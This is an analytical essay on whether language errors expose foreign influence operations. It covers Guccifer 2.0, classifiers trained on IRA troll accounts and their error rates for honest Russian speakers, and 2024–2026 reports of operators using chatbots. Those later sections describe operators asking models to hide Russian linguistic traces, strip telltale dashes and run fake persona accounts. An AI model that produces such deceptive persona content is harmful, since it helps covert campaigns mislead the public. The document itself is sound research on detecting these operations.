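
In June 2016, someone calling himself Guccifer 2.0 claimed to have broken into the computers of the US Democratic National Committee. He said he was a Romanian working alone, but security experts suspected the Russian government. The technology site Motherboard interviewed him by online chat and asked him to explain the hack in Romanian. He sent a few short sentences, which native speakers found full of mistakes, and said he did not want to "waste" his time on more.

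In *Why Does DNC Hacker Guccifer 2.0 Talk Like This*, the site reported that Romanians who read the chat thought his word for "watermark" was unusual and some of his sentences were badly constructed. They also noticed that he typed accented letters such as "ă" and "ț", though native speakers usually leave out the accents when chatting. When the interviewer pressed him for more Romanian, he replied in English, "Man, I'm not a pupil at school."

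His failure to hold a simple conversation in Romanian was strong evidence against his story, because almost anyone who grew up speaking the language can do so. Errors in English are much weaker evidence, because people of many backgrounds make them. Investigators can rarely use a conversation test, since it requires a suspect who claims a particular first language and is willing to talk.

The experts disagreed about the hacker's first language. He sometimes left out articles in English, which a specialist in Slavic grammar found surprising for a Romanian because Romanian has them. A Russian teacher at Columbia University thought that "I've already told!", without "you", might come from a Russian or other Slavic speaker. But M.J. Connolly, a linguist at Boston College, saw "no smoking gun". He thought many of the features were not Russian, and that the hacker might be from Moldova, where people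 speak both Romanian and Russian.

His English was also uneven, perfect in one answer and broken in the next. He gave two reporters the same answer word for word. Motherboard suggested that he had prepared some answers in advance and improvised the rest. An investigator with only the prepared answers would have found few language errors.

Technical evidence pointed more clearly to Russia. According to The Moscow Times' *Hacker Calls US Accusations Against Russia Hysteria* (2017), Guccifer 2.0 had contacted reporters through a VPN (a service that hides a user's location) that was available only in Russian. In July 2018, a US grand jury charged twelve officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over the hacking. According to the US Department of Justice's *Grand Jury Indicts 12 Russian Intelligence Officers for Hacking Offenses*, the indictment alleges that the officers invented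 Guccifer 2.0 and that, on 15 June 2016, they used a server in Moscow to search for English words and phrases that later appeared in his first blog post.

The phrases the officers searched for included "some hundred sheets" and "think twice about", according to emptywheel's *The Russian Hack* (2018). They were presumably checking their English, although "some hundred sheets" still sounds foreign. The linguists could not agree on the writer's first language, but the search records linked particular phrases to a server in Moscow. If the allegation is correct, the officers' attempt to improve the text left better evidence than the errors in it. An operator who asks a chatbot to correct a draft may leave a similar record with the company that runs it.

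### Shared errors and faked errors

The Slavic specialist whom Motherboard consulted pointed out that all East and West Slavic languages lack articles, so a writer who omits them in English is not necessarily a Russian speaker. Connolly described the hacker's style as a kind of internet English that people across Eastern Europe share.

Language errors can fail to identify the culprit when the suspects are neighbours. In August 2018, Secondary Infektion's usual websites carried a supposed Ukrainian government document. If it was genuine, Ukraine had been behind the forged NATO letter and other fake evidence of Russian interference in Sweden's election. Missing articles could not show whether Russians or Ukrainians had written the English, because neither language has articles.

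The operation's posts in other languages were more informative than its English ones. Graphika found non-native errors in its Ukrainian posts but not in its Russian ones. This fits Russian operators better than Ukrainian ones, although many Ukrainians grew up speaking Russian and might also make mistakes in Ukrainian. When a suspect writes in several languages, an analyst may therefore learn more from the language without errors than from the errors in English.

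Nimmo and colleagues rejected the Ukrainian explanation for a different reason. For the document to be genuine, Ukraine's information ministry would have had to copy the operation's methods almost two years before anyone exposed them. It would also have had to carelessly leak its own plan, despite being skilled enough to copy those methods.

A post's date also helps investigators judge whether its errors are faked. DFRLab reports that after October 2016 a number of Western users claimed to be Russian, apparently to provoke opponents and discredit researchers. It therefore advises investigators to examine an account's whole history and to be more cautious with recent posts. A misused "a" or "the" in a tweet from 2015 is better evidence of a foreign operator than the same error in 2018, because fewer people had a reason to fake it.

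Timing can't rule out deception by a professional. Motherboard suggested that the people behind Guccifer 2.0 might have been making mistakes on purpose to confuse investigators. Such an actor needs to leave only enough contradictory clues to make experts disagree, and doesn't have to imitate a Russian speaker convincingly. Language models could make such imitation easier.

### Copied text, translation and hired writers

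Long before chatbots, operators could avoid errors that marked them as foreign by not writing the English themselves. The easiest way was to repeat what native speakers had written. DFRLab shows known troll accounts retweeting independent users' posts about the war in Syria. Those retweets contained none of the operators' own language.

Later accounts relied far more on copying. In October 2019, Facebook removed 50 Instagram accounts that posted about American politics. It traced them to Russia and found some links to the IRA (Graphika, *The IRACopyPasta Campaign*, 2019). Nimmo, François and colleagues (2020) report in *IRA Again* that these accounts largely copied their content from real users. Copying also helps with cultural mimicry, because the text already has the slang and assumptions of the community the operator wants to join. But an investigator may be able to find the original by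 searching, and the operator can only post what someone else has already said.

Machine translation was a poorer option. Guccifer 2.0's Romanian was so bad that people suspected him of using an online translator, according to The Moscow Times. If he did, it didn't make him pass for a Romanian. Graphika thought that Secondary Infektion's posts were too fluent to be machine translations, and inferred that the operation had people who could write in at least seven languages. That inference relied on machine translation being poor at the time. Later experiments measured how much of a writer's first language can still be detected in text produced with newer systems.

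Operators could also hire people who knew the language better. In March 2020, researchers and Facebook exposed an operation linked to the IRA that had employed activists in Ghana to write its posts. English is Ghana's official language, so the writers were unlikely to make a Russian speaker's errors. Their English might still have differed from an American's, but looking for signs of Russian would not have revealed those differences.

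The best-documented example of hiring is Peace Data, a website that claimed to be an independent news organisation and published in English and Arabic. People linked to the IRA ran it, using invented editors with computer-generated faces. At first they copied articles from other sites. From mid-March 2020 they also published original articles in English, written by freelancers who apparently did not know who they were working for. Some said it was their first paid writing job. One advertisement offered $75 an article and asked for at least ten "freelancers with the lowest rates".

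The site published more than 500 articles in English between February and August 2020. Even if the operators had paid $75 for each one, they would have spent less than $40,000. A small operation could therefore afford fluent English, although the freelancers could not write every comment and reply that a large network of fake accounts would need.

The operators still had to write some English themselves. They misspelled "reduce" in a new headline for one copied article, which began "Calls to reduse GHG emissions". An invented editor called Alex Lacusta usually used a direct quotation as the accompanying text when sharing articles in Facebook groups. Nimmo and colleagues suggest this may have been a way to avoid language errors.

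Language does not seem to have helped expose the site. The FBI told Facebook about the network's activity elsewhere, and Facebook's investigation found links to people who had worked with the IRA. On 1 September 2020, the company announced that it had removed 13 accounts and two pages. The English page had only 198 likes, so fluent writing had not brought it much of an audience.

The freelancers' English revealed nothing about Peace Data's editors, but hiring them created another source of evidence. Nimmo and colleagues point out that an operation that uses outsiders creates witnesses who can describe how it worked. After Peace Data was exposed, a writer who had turned down an offer from it spoke with several people who had accepted. According to that writer's article, which the Social Science Research Council excerpted, some contributors told journalists that the editors steered their work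 in a pro-Russian direction.

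## What classifiers trained on Russian troll accounts learned, 2018–2019

Investigators who collected the language errors of the Internet Research Agency (IRA) rarely counted them, or counted how often Americans made the same ones. Counting became possible in late 2017 and 2018, when the US Congress, Twitter and Reddit published lists of accounts linked to the agency. Researchers used these lists to train classifiers that could tell trolls from other users, often quite accurately. Missing articles ("a" and "the") seem to have contributed little to that accuracy.

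### Removing the easiest clues

*Characterizing the Internet Research Agency's Social Media Operations* (Boyd, Spangher and colleagues, 2018) compared 969 IRA Twitter accounts with 1,078 other accounts that tweeted in English during the same period. The researchers removed retweets, hashtags and all tweets containing links, to leave as much of the operators' own writing as possible. Software then labelled each word with its part of speech, and the researchers counted about 1,000 short sequences of these labels.

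A classifier easily separated the two groups of accounts, but Boyd and colleagues did not think this meant much, because groups can differ for superficial reasons, such as one posting headlines and the other chatting with friends. They adapted a method called unmasking to find out how much of the difference was superficial.

Koppel, Schler and Bonchek-Dokow (2007), in *Measuring Differentiability*, had developed unmasking to decide whether the same author wrote two long texts. One of their examples was Nathaniel Hawthorne's novel *The House of the Seven Gables*. Using only the 250 most common words, a classifier could distinguish it from the works of Herman Melville and James Fenimore Cooper with over 98% accuracy. But it could distinguish the novel from Hawthorne's own *The Scarlet Letter* just as well, largely because one book uses "she" more and the other uses "he" more. Unmasking removes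 such clues in rounds:

1. Train a classifier to tell the two sets of texts apart, and measure its accuracy on passages left out of the training.
2. Delete the few features that helped it most.
3. Train a new classifier on the remaining features, and repeat.

Accuracy should collapse after a few rounds if one author wrote both texts, as it did for Hawthorne, and fall slowly if two authors did. Koppel and his co-authors tested the method on 209 author-book pairs, using 21 nineteenth-century books, and it classified 95.7% of the pairs correctly.

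Boyd and colleagues applied the same procedure to the two groups of Twitter accounts, and the trolls remained distinguishable from the ordinary accounts round after round. As a check, they split the ordinary accounts at random and tried to tell the halves apart. Accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing. The researchers concluded that the trolls were writing their own tweets, not repeating those of native speakers, and that their sentence patterns suggested they came from a place where English is not the native language.

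Neither conclusion is safe, because unmasking measures how deep a difference goes but not what causes it. News posts and personal chat differ in almost every sentence, so deleting a few features at a time might never make them look alike, even if Americans wrote both. Trolls who copied American headlines would also have remained distinguishable from ordinary users. The random split can't rule this out, because both halves contained the same mixture of accounts.

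A better test would have also included honest Russian speakers tweeting in English and Americans tweeting mainly about politics. If the trolls had resembled the Russian speakers and differed from the political Americans, a foreign first language would have been the more likely explanation. Boyd and colleagues had neither group, and they left it to later work to identify patterns that come specifically from Russian.

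### Few emoji, but no shortage of articles

Boyd and colleagues also looked for the features that differed most between the groups. They ask readers to treat these results as tentative.

| Feature | Trolls | Ordinary accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Emoji and interjections such as "wow" | 0.8% | 4.0% |
| Internet slang | 0.8% | 2.4% |
| Swear words | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| "I", "me", "my" | 3.0% | 6.3% |
| All personal pronouns | 8.1% | 11.3% |
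| "We", "us", "our" | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| Words of more than six letters | 19.1% | 13.4% |

The trolls were also about five times as likely to put a name straight after a colon, a pattern common in headlines. None of these features is an error. Together they make up a formal, impersonal style that one might expect from someone paid to post about politics, whatever their first language.

The trolls did not differ detectably from other users in how often they used "a", "an" and "the". Boyd and colleagues remark on this because missing articles are supposed to be the classic sign of a Russian speaker. They add that they did not test for the wrong choice of article, such as "the" where English needs "a". A simple count would also miss errors that cancel out, as when one troll adds an unneeded article ("We need fight the terrorism") and another leaves one out.

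The statistical test was also very strict. When researchers test many features at once, some will differ by chance, so Boyd and colleagues used a correction that multiplies each p-value (the probability of a difference that large arising by chance) by the number of tests. If they corrected for all thousand or so sequences, even a difference that chance would produce only once in a thousand tests would have counted as no difference. Their result therefore makes a severe shortage of articles unlikely, but the test could have missed a mild one.

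*Linguistic Cues to Deception* (Addawood, Badawy and colleagues, 2019) did find that trolls used significantly fewer articles ("a," "an" and "the") than other people who tweeted around the 2016 election. But 27% of the trolls' tweets that year were in Russian. If the count included those tweets, they would have lowered the share of English articles however good the trolls' English was.

The statistics therefore give little support to the popular belief that grammar gave the IRA away. Investigators quoted real errors, such as "the terrorism", but these were probably too rare to affect the averages much, and readers remember them better than correct tweets. A grammar checker would have left the tweets' most distinctive features untouched, whereas asking a language model to make them sound casual would have changed more.

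### Office hours in Moscow

Boyd and colleagues found clearer evidence of the operators' location in their working hours. The IRA launched the overwhelming majority of its about 3,500 Facebook advertisements between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. Moscow time. Its Twitter accounts were active at all times of day, but most of their activity fell within the same hours. Advertisement launches and Twitter activity both peaked at 5 p.m. The agency also paid for many of the advertisements in roubles. The researchers concluded that it had made no serious attempt to hide its location.

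The peak in posting at 5 p.m. Moscow time isn't very revealing, because that is 9 or 10 a.m. in New York, a sensible time to reach Americans. Posting that starts at 9 a.m. in Moscow is more suspicious, because it is then the middle of the night in New York. Such a schedule suggests a time zone, which Moscow shares with Minsk and Nairobi, but doesn't identify the employer. An operator can also schedule posts in advance, but improving a post's English doesn't change when it appears.

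### What the more accurate classifiers relied on

Boyd and colleagues wanted to describe the trolls, while other researchers wanted to find them among a much larger number of ordinary users. In *Still Out There*, Im, Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2019) hoped to find trolls that were still active. They trained a classifier on 2,286 IRA accounts and 171,291 accounts in the United States, using up to 200 tweets from each account and details of its profile and behaviour.

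The classifier caught 83.5% of the trolls (its recall), and 78.5% of the accounts it flagged were trolls (its precision). Its AUC was 98.9%, which means it would score a randomly chosen troll higher than a randomly chosen ordinary account 98.9% of the time.

Im and colleagues also trained a separate classifier on each kind of evidence. The best one used only words and two-word phrases, excluding very common words, and had an AUC of 98%. The most distinctive word was "fukushima2015", a reference to the nuclear disaster in Japan, which appeared 12,498 times in the trolls' tweets and once in everyone else's. "Ukraine" was third, followed by the Russian words for "on" and "not". These words reflect the subjects of past campaigns and the trolls' occasional use of Russian, so an operator could avoid all of them without improving their English.

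A classifier that used only 179 very common words, such as articles and prepositions, came closer to testing for a foreign first language. Im and colleagues included these words because non-native speakers use them at different rates from native speakers. The classifier caught 39% of the trolls. Its precision was 14%, roughly ten times better than picking accounts at random, but about six out of seven flagged accounts were still ordinary. Lists of common words also include pronouns, and the trolls in Boyd and colleagues' sample used "I" half as often as other people, so the classifier may have been picking up the trolls' impersonal style.

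Im and colleagues then applied the full classifier to 39,103 accounts whose status was unknown and that had recently mentioned prominent political journalists. It flagged 1,466 of them, or 3.7%. Three trained raters examined 50 of the flagged accounts, mixed with 50 others. For 35 of the flagged accounts, at least two raters thought the account was more likely than not to be a troll, and the researchers concluded that about 70% of the flags were right.

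This check is weak, because the raters looked for frequent tweeting, new accounts and purely political content, which are much the same signs the classifier used. Angry Americans show them too. The earlier results imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about 0.3% of ordinary accounts. At that rate, it would have flagged about 120 of the 39,103 accounts even if none were trolls, but it flagged twelve times as many. Either trolls were very common among people writing to journalists, or the classifier made far more mistakes about politically active people than about the random Americans in its training data. By mid-January 2019, Twitter had suspended four of the flagged accounts, and another eight had disappeared.

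Psychologists have proposed that liars write differently from honest people, for example by avoiding "I" and hedging more. Addawood and colleagues measured 49 such cues in the tweets of 1,148 trolls and more than a million other users. Their best classifier had a recall of 88% and an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 82%.

However, the most useful features were the numbers of hashtags, retweets and tweets, followed by the number of nouns and the average tweet length. Several predictions about deception also failed. The trolls hedged less and used less emotional language than other users, though the theory predicted more of both. The classifier seems to have recognised accounts that tweeted a lot and used many hashtags, which is useful for finding this operation but is little evidence about lying or first languages.

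*TexTrolls* (Ghanem, Buscaldi and Rosso, 2019) provides the best evidence that the trolls' English was detectably foreign. Its classifier used features from native language identification: common words, parts of speech and the grammatical relations between words. With these features alone, it had an F1 score of 0.91, averaged over trolls and ordinary users, compared with 0.88 for features such as hashtags, capital letters and tweet length. The ordinary users were 94,643 people in the United States who had tweeted about the 2016 election, so the two groups had more topics in common than in most of the other studies.

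Even so, the comparison included no Russian speakers who weren't trolls, and the trolls had about 910 tweets each on average, while the ordinary users had about 21. A word that someone uses in 1% of their tweets will be missing from about four out of five samples of 21 tweets, but from almost no sample of 910. Since the classifier used averages over each account's tweets, it could have learned to recognise large samples instead of foreign English.

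The studies also disagree about the trolls' language. Boyd and colleagues found that trolls used fewer pronouns and swear words than ordinary Twitter users. Ghanem and colleagues found that trolls used both in a larger share of their tweets than people discussing the election did. The two studies used different measures and comparison groups, and trolls could easily seem less chatty than people talking with friends but chattier than people arguing about a debate. The evidence on prepositions also conflicts. Ghanem and colleagues link some of their classifier's most useful words to earlier evidence that Russian speakers use many prepositions in English, but Addawood and colleagues found that trolls used fewer prepositions than other users. If Russian grammar affected how often trolls used prepositions, the direction of the difference should be more consistent across studies.

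All of these classifiers could learn only from trolls who had been caught. Addawood and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how the list of trolls they used was compiled. If Twitter found some of the accounts by their hashtags or posting habits, a classifier trained on the list would learn Twitter's criteria. Operators who wrote better English and were more careful might be missing from the list, or even be counted among the ordinary users.

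### How often honest Russian speakers look like trolls

In *Towards Ethical Content-Based Detection of Online Influence Campaigns*, Crothers, Japkowicz and Viktor (2019) tested on Reddit whether a classifier could tell a troll from an honest Russian speaker, which none of the Twitter studies did. They trained a classifier based on the language model BERT to tell sentences by 944 suspected IRA accounts from sentences in randomly chosen comments. It classified one sentence at a time and was right about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and it identified 75% of the troll sentences.

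The researchers then gave the classifier sentences by people who displayed their country next to their username, one group from Russia and the other from English-speaking countries. Assuming that none of them worked for an influence operation, every flag was a mistake, and the share of sentences flagged was the classifier's false positive rate. The researchers measured this rate with names visible and with names masked. They also looked separately at sentences containing one of the ten names that the trolls mentioned most, such as Trump, Russia and Bitcoin.

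| Innocent sentences | False positive rate, names visible | False positive rate, names masked |
|---|---|---|
| By Russian speakers | 63.8% | 43.7% |
| By native English speakers | 38.8% | 36.1% |
| By Russian speakers, with a common troll name | 70.1% | 56.6% |
| By native English speakers, with a common troll name | 54.5% | 52.0% |

With names visible, the classifier flagged 75% of the troll sentences and 64% of the sentences by honest Russian speakers. The likelihood ratio is about 1.2, so a flag barely helps distinguish trolls from honest Russian speakers.

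Masking reduced the gap between Russian and native English speakers from 25 percentage points to less than 8, so most of the gap came from the names people mentioned rather than from their English. The rest may reflect grammar and word choice, but it is not purely linguistic, because masking leaves many other clues to a sentence's topic in place.

Subject matter also affected how often the classifier wrongly flagged native speakers. The scores on the original test imply that it flagged about 27% of sentences from random Reddit comments. In the second test, where the native speakers had posted in forums about Europe, it flagged 39% of their sentences.

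In a later thesis, *Ethical Detection of Online Influence Campaigns Using Transformer Language Models*, Crothers (2020) traces the remaining gap to the choice of training data. The troll sentences came mostly from Russian speakers and the innocent ones mostly from native English speakers, so the classifier could do well by learning to recognise a writer's first language. Crothers and colleagues suggest adding innocent sentences by non-native speakers to the training data, which would make that shortcut less useful, but did not test this. They also expect that classifiers trained on other countries' operations would put speakers of other languages at similar risk.

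### When trolls are rare

Crothers and colleagues trained and tested their classifier on equal numbers of troll and innocent sentences. On a real site, nearly all sentences are innocent, so a larger share of the classifier's flags would be false alarms.

Suppose that trolls wrote one sentence in every 1,000, and that native English speakers wrote the rest. Out of a million sentences:

- Trolls wrote 1,000, and the classifier flags 75% of them, or 750.
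- Other people wrote 999,000, and it flags 38.8% of them, or about 387,600.

Of roughly 388,000 flags, 750 are correct, or about 0.2%. A sentence picked at random has a 0.1% chance of coming from a troll, so a flag only doubles that chance. Masking names barely changes the result. If Russian speakers had written the non-troll sentences, only about 0.12% of flags would be correct.

A site would judge an account on many sentences rather than one, which makes a classifier far more accurate but mainly helps native speakers. Suppose a site suspends every account with at least 60 of 100 sentences flagged, and each sentence is an independent test at the rates Crothers and colleagues measured with names visible. The site would catch nearly all the trolls and suspend almost no native English speakers, but it would also suspend about four in five honest Russian speakers. At a threshold of 70, it would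 still catch about nine in ten trolls and would suspend about one in eight honest Russian speakers. Real people vary more than this calculation allows, and those who often write about American politics would be most at risk of wrongful suspension. A site that tested its system only on native speakers would see excellent results at either threshold.

The better classifiers would also lose precision if trolls were rarer. Im and colleagues' classifier had a precision of 78.5% when trolls made up just over 1% of the accounts. If trolls were one account in 1,000 and the error rates stayed the same, only about a fifth of the accounts it flagged would be trolls.

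Feehan's dissertation *Framing Influence* (2026) reaches a bleaker conclusion about classifiers that use only the content of posts. Feehan trained models to distinguish American politicians, politically engaged users and random users by their moral, emotional and partisan language, then applied them to IRA accounts. Catching 70–90% of the Russian accounts meant flagging most of the American ones too. Even if Russian accounts made up 1% of the total, less than 1% of flags would be correct, which is no better than choosing accounts at random. The results show how much the trolls' rhetoric resembled ordinary American political talk. The models were not trained on troll accounts or designed to look for signs of a first language, so the results don't show how well a classifier built for that would do. Feehan recommends using such models alongside evidence such as coordinated posting to help investigators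 decide where to look, but not to enforce rules.

A site that treats foreign English as a sign of deceit wrongly flags honest non-native speakers more often than honest native speakers. A Russian emigrant who criticises the Kremlin may write about the same politicians as the trolls did and share some of their habits in English. A classifier cannot determine from the text of a single comment whether the writer is sincere or working for someone else. Reddit could check the emigrant's connection data before acting on a flag, but an outside researcher who published a list of suspected trolls could not.

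## How operators used chatbots and what the providers saw, 2024–2026

A company that runs a chatbot can see far more of an influence operation than the public can, including the operator's instructions, drafts and uploaded files, and details of the account and internet connection. Providers have published some of this evidence since 2024. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had exposed 30 covert influence operations by October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

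OpenAI's reports provide strong evidence that operators use models to write in foreign languages and that some ask for help hiding where they come from. It is harder to tell from the reports how well the models hide operators' origins, because OpenAI describes what operators did but seldom examines the language of the resulting text.

### The first five operations

OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (May 2024) describes five operations that the company had stopped in the previous three months.

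| Operation | Origin | What it used the models to write |
|---|---|---|
| Bad Grammar | Russia | Short political comments in Russian and English for Telegram, a messaging app |
| Doppelganger | Russia | Comments in five languages, and translations and edits of articles in English and French |
| Spamouflage | China | Posts in languages including Chinese, English, Japanese and Korean |
| International Union of Virtual Media | Iran | Long articles and headlines, some of them translated |
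| Zero Zeno | STOIC, a company in Israel | Articles and comments |

OpenAI concluded that all five groups produced more text, with fewer language errors, than their staff could have managed alone. Its investigators could see both the instructions and the results. Their judgement is plausible, but they published no error counts to support it.

Bad Grammar was a partial exception. It got its name from the faulty English in its posts, even though its operators had access to a model that could have corrected them. It also posted a model's refusal to write what an operator had asked for, along with the model's explanation. Both slips are easier to understand given that none of the five groups relied on models alone. They also posted text that staff had written themselves and memes copied from the internet, and a model can only remove foreign errors from text that someone gives it.

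OpenAI measured the operations' reach with the Breakout Scale. Ben Nimmo, who led the Secondary Infektion study, published it through the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, in 2020, and was working at OpenAI by 2024. The scale has six categories, roughly as follows:

1. The operation posts on one platform and reaches nobody beyond its own accounts.
2. It posts on several platforms without reaching real communities, or reaches them on only one.
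3. It reaches real communities on several platforms.
4. Mainstream media pick up its material.
5. Politicians or celebrities amplify it.
6. It leads to a change in policy, some other concrete action or a call for violence.

By this standard, the trade documents that Jeremy Corbyn presented in 2019 would put Secondary Infektion in at least category 5. The scale measures how far material spreads, not whether it changes anyone's mind. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, treats it as an open question whether foreign campaigns influence public opinion, even though AI can increase the quantity and quality of what they post.

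None of the five operations in the May 2024 report scored above 2. KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel* quotes Nimmo saying that AI gives operators more text and better translations but doesn't solve their main problem, distribution. Secondary Infektion had the same problem before chatbots existed.

### Personas and performance reviews, 2025

In January 2025, Google reported that influence operators had used its Gemini models to write text, translate it and adapt it to particular audiences. Iranian groups accounted for about three-quarters of that use. In April, Anthropic described a commercial operation that used its model, Claude, to run more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook for several clients. The operators used Claude to write replies in each persona's voice and language and to decide when an account should like, share or comment on a post.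 The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real users, but none of the posts went viral.

An operation like this one uses the model for cultural mimicry. The operator describes a persona once, and the model writes every later reply in that persona's voice. Staff who get tired or change shifts would find that consistency hard to maintain.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes the return of Storm-2035, an Iranian operation the company had banned before. The operation used ChatGPT to write short posts in English and Spanish for accounts that posed as people in countries such as the United States, Britain and Venezuela.

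"Sneer Review", a Chinese operation from the same period, mostly didn't need to disguise its operators' first language. It wrote dozens of comments in Chinese attacking *Reversed Front*, a Taiwanese game about resisting the Chinese Communist Party, and then a long article claiming that the game had met with widespread criticism. The same users also had ChatGPT write what looked to OpenAI like internal policy documents or performance reviews. Operators in several later cases did the same, which revealed a great deal about their work to OpenAI.

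### Argentinian Spanish and missing dashes, February 2026

OpenAI disclosed most of its well-documented cases in 2026. The table lists seven of them in order of publication.

| Operation | Language of the instructions | Main uses | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trolling Stone | Mostly Russian, some English | Translating articles, writing articles and comments | Low 4 |
| No Bell | Mostly English, some Russian | Writing articles and posts | Low 4 |
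| Data Center Bandwagon | Chinese | Writing comments, editing work reports | No breakout found |
| Tech and Tariffs | Chinese | Writing comments, editing work reports | 1 |
| Burke Institute campaign | Russian | Writing posts and comments | Low 3 |
| Dark Clark | Mostly Russian | Writing internal reports | 5 |
| Bogus Bylines | Mostly Persian | Correcting articles, writing pitches and comments | 4 for articles, 2 for comments |

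OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes "Trolling Stone", an operation that defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. Its users translated Russian articles about the case into Argentinian Spanish and published some of them on Facebook pages that posed as Argentine news outlets. Other users wrote comments praising the articles or attacking the Argentine edition of *Rolling Stone*, which had published a critical report on Rudnev.

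OpenAI placed the users in Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay, and probably also in Argentina and Kazakhstan. The user in Pakistan, whom it linked to a for-hire business, wrote instructions in English, while the others mainly used Russian. Some of these locations matched public information on Facebook, which showed that people in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan managed several of the supposedly Argentine pages.

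The pages had only a few hundred followers each, but some of the operation's articles appeared on regional news sites in Argentina, which explains its rating of 4. OpenAI did not assess whether the Spanish would have convinced an Argentine reader. Editors may have published the articles because the Spanish was convincing, or because they were short of material.

"No Bell" was a single account, probably in Russia, that produced articles about African politics. Many of them appeared on African news sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a scholar with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no credible evidence that he existed, and his photograph matched one of a law student in St. Petersburg. The user mostly wrote to ChatGPT in English, so the language of those instructions would not have exposed them. But they sometimes pasted in Russian-language feedback on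 the articles, which they said came from their manager.

Operators in both cases tried to hide signs that a model had written their text. ChatGPT used so many long dashes that readers had come to treat them as evidence of machine writing. The No Bell user sometimes asked for text without them, and told the model to write in the style of a human journalist. In one article published in Ghana, someone had deleted the dashes afterwards and left a garbled sentence. Dashes were also removed from at least one Trolling Stone article before publication. An operator who uses a model to avoid sounding foreign may therefore have to edit the result to avoid sounding like a model, and each manual edit can introduce a mistake.

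A third Russian operation in the report, "Fish Food", allows a rare comparison between similar texts. Its users were linked to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X. They used ChatGPT to write batches of short English comments. Accounts that seemed to come from different parts of the world then posted them. Some posts received tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch received almost none. The same model wrote them for the same user, so the quality of the English is unlikely to explain the difference. OpenAI attributes it mainly to the popularity of the accounts.

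### Posing as Americans in Chinese, June 2026

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. The operators of one group, "Data Center Bandwagon", wrote instructions in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, asking for comments in the voices of Americans from various backgrounds. The comments blamed data centres and AI for rising electricity bills.

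The operators drew on an existing grievance, using a regional newspaper's report about the prices that a power grid operator pays to secure enough generating capacity. They asked ChatGPT to write comments arguing that data centres were raising those prices and that households were paying for it. Accounts on X posted the comments alongside links to real news. A reader who suspected the accounts would have found a genuine article behind the claim and English that was not based on a Chinese speaker's draft.

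Some of the operation's personas were Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers, clerks and investors. They encouraged a former Chinese police officer in the US to talk about the country's "dark side". Traces of Chinese in their English would not have seemed suspicious, because they fitted the biography. Operators can use such personas to avoid the problem of sounding foreign without a model's help.

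The strongest evidence of who the operators were came from their office work. They had ChatGPT write and polish work reports, and uploaded a separate strategy report. From these and other signs, OpenAI concluded that they probably belonged to a social media team at a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments. One report contained a plan for Facebook, in which the team would create trustworthy personas with ordinary daily lives, have the accounts interact with one another, and keep spare accounts in case Facebook removed some. The plan focused more on making the accounts look real and keeping them running than on the language of individual posts.

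The second group, "Tech and Tariffs", criticised American tariffs and technology policy. Its users often asked for short, colloquial comments in bulk. They wanted text in English, Italian and Japanese, and in Traditional Chinese characters for readers in Taiwan. One user called the fake accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for accounts that flood a site with comments. Others used terms typical of China's police. OpenAI could not identify their employer.

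Neither group attracted much attention, although both could generate as many fluent comments in an American voice as they wanted. OpenAI found little or no visible engagement with most of the "Tech and Tariffs" posts it identified, and no evidence that the data centre campaign had spread beyond its own accounts.

### An instruction to hide Russian, August 2026

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the case most relevant to first-language traces. The company banned a group of accounts, very likely in Russia, that promoted a supposed think tank called the International Burke Institute. The users wrote to ChatGPT in Russian and asked for social media posts and comments, mostly in English. They also told it to hide any linguistic clues that they were Russian.

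OpenAI does not quote the instruction or report whether the posts were free of such clues. The operators may not have needed the instruction, since they supplied no English draft, although a model that receives instructions in Russian might still translate a Russian phrase too literally. But the request was direct evidence of an intent to deceive. People have fewer innocent reasons to ask in Russian for comments by supposedly ordinary users, with every sign of Russian removed, than to ask for help correcting their English.

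The same campaign made conspicuous language errors in texts that ChatGPT had not written. An article on the institute's website called the German government the "Svetofor coalition". Germans call a coalition of the red, yellow and green parties the *Ampelkoalition*, or traffic-light coalition, and *svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages. OpenAI thinks someone wrote the article in a Slavic language and put it through a machine translator, which left the word untranslated. Another text on the site referred to Germany as "she", which is old-fashioned in English but matches the grammatical gender of the country's name in Russian.

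One of the ChatGPT users had also made a profile picture for a Telegram channel called American Observer. The channel's description included the phrase "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy", which an American reader would find odd even without a classifier.

The old linguistic signs still appeared in 2026, but only in part of the campaign. An investigator could have found signs of a Slavic language on the website but might have found none in the comments. Like missing articles, *svetofor* could not have shown that the writer was in Russia. OpenAI concluded that from information about the accounts.

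The operators copied most of the website's research, which hid their own language. OpenAI checked 36 articles that the site linked to named experts and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. The site credited a paper on migration to an Australian professor of food science.

The campaign's posts typically had few views. Its Telegram channels had around 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, but their topics included German, French and Polish politics as well as the institute.

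The institute rejects the accusation that it is not a legitimate think tank. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), it argues that other people's use of its work is not evidence of cooperation or funding. OpenAI says it cannot determine how the operators in Russia were connected to the institute or to a few people in Israel who appear to have represented it.

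Others have confirmed part of this account. Susan Aaronson, a professor at George Washington University whom the site listed as an expert, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that she had no association with it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, the site also listed at least three of the council's current or former experts, none of whom had heard of the institute. This is good evidence that the institute misused scholars' names, but the link to Russia still depends mainly on OpenAI's records.

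### Reports to the boss and articles by nobody, October 2026

On 8 October 2026, the company published OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, about two operations that hid behind invented organisations and journalists.
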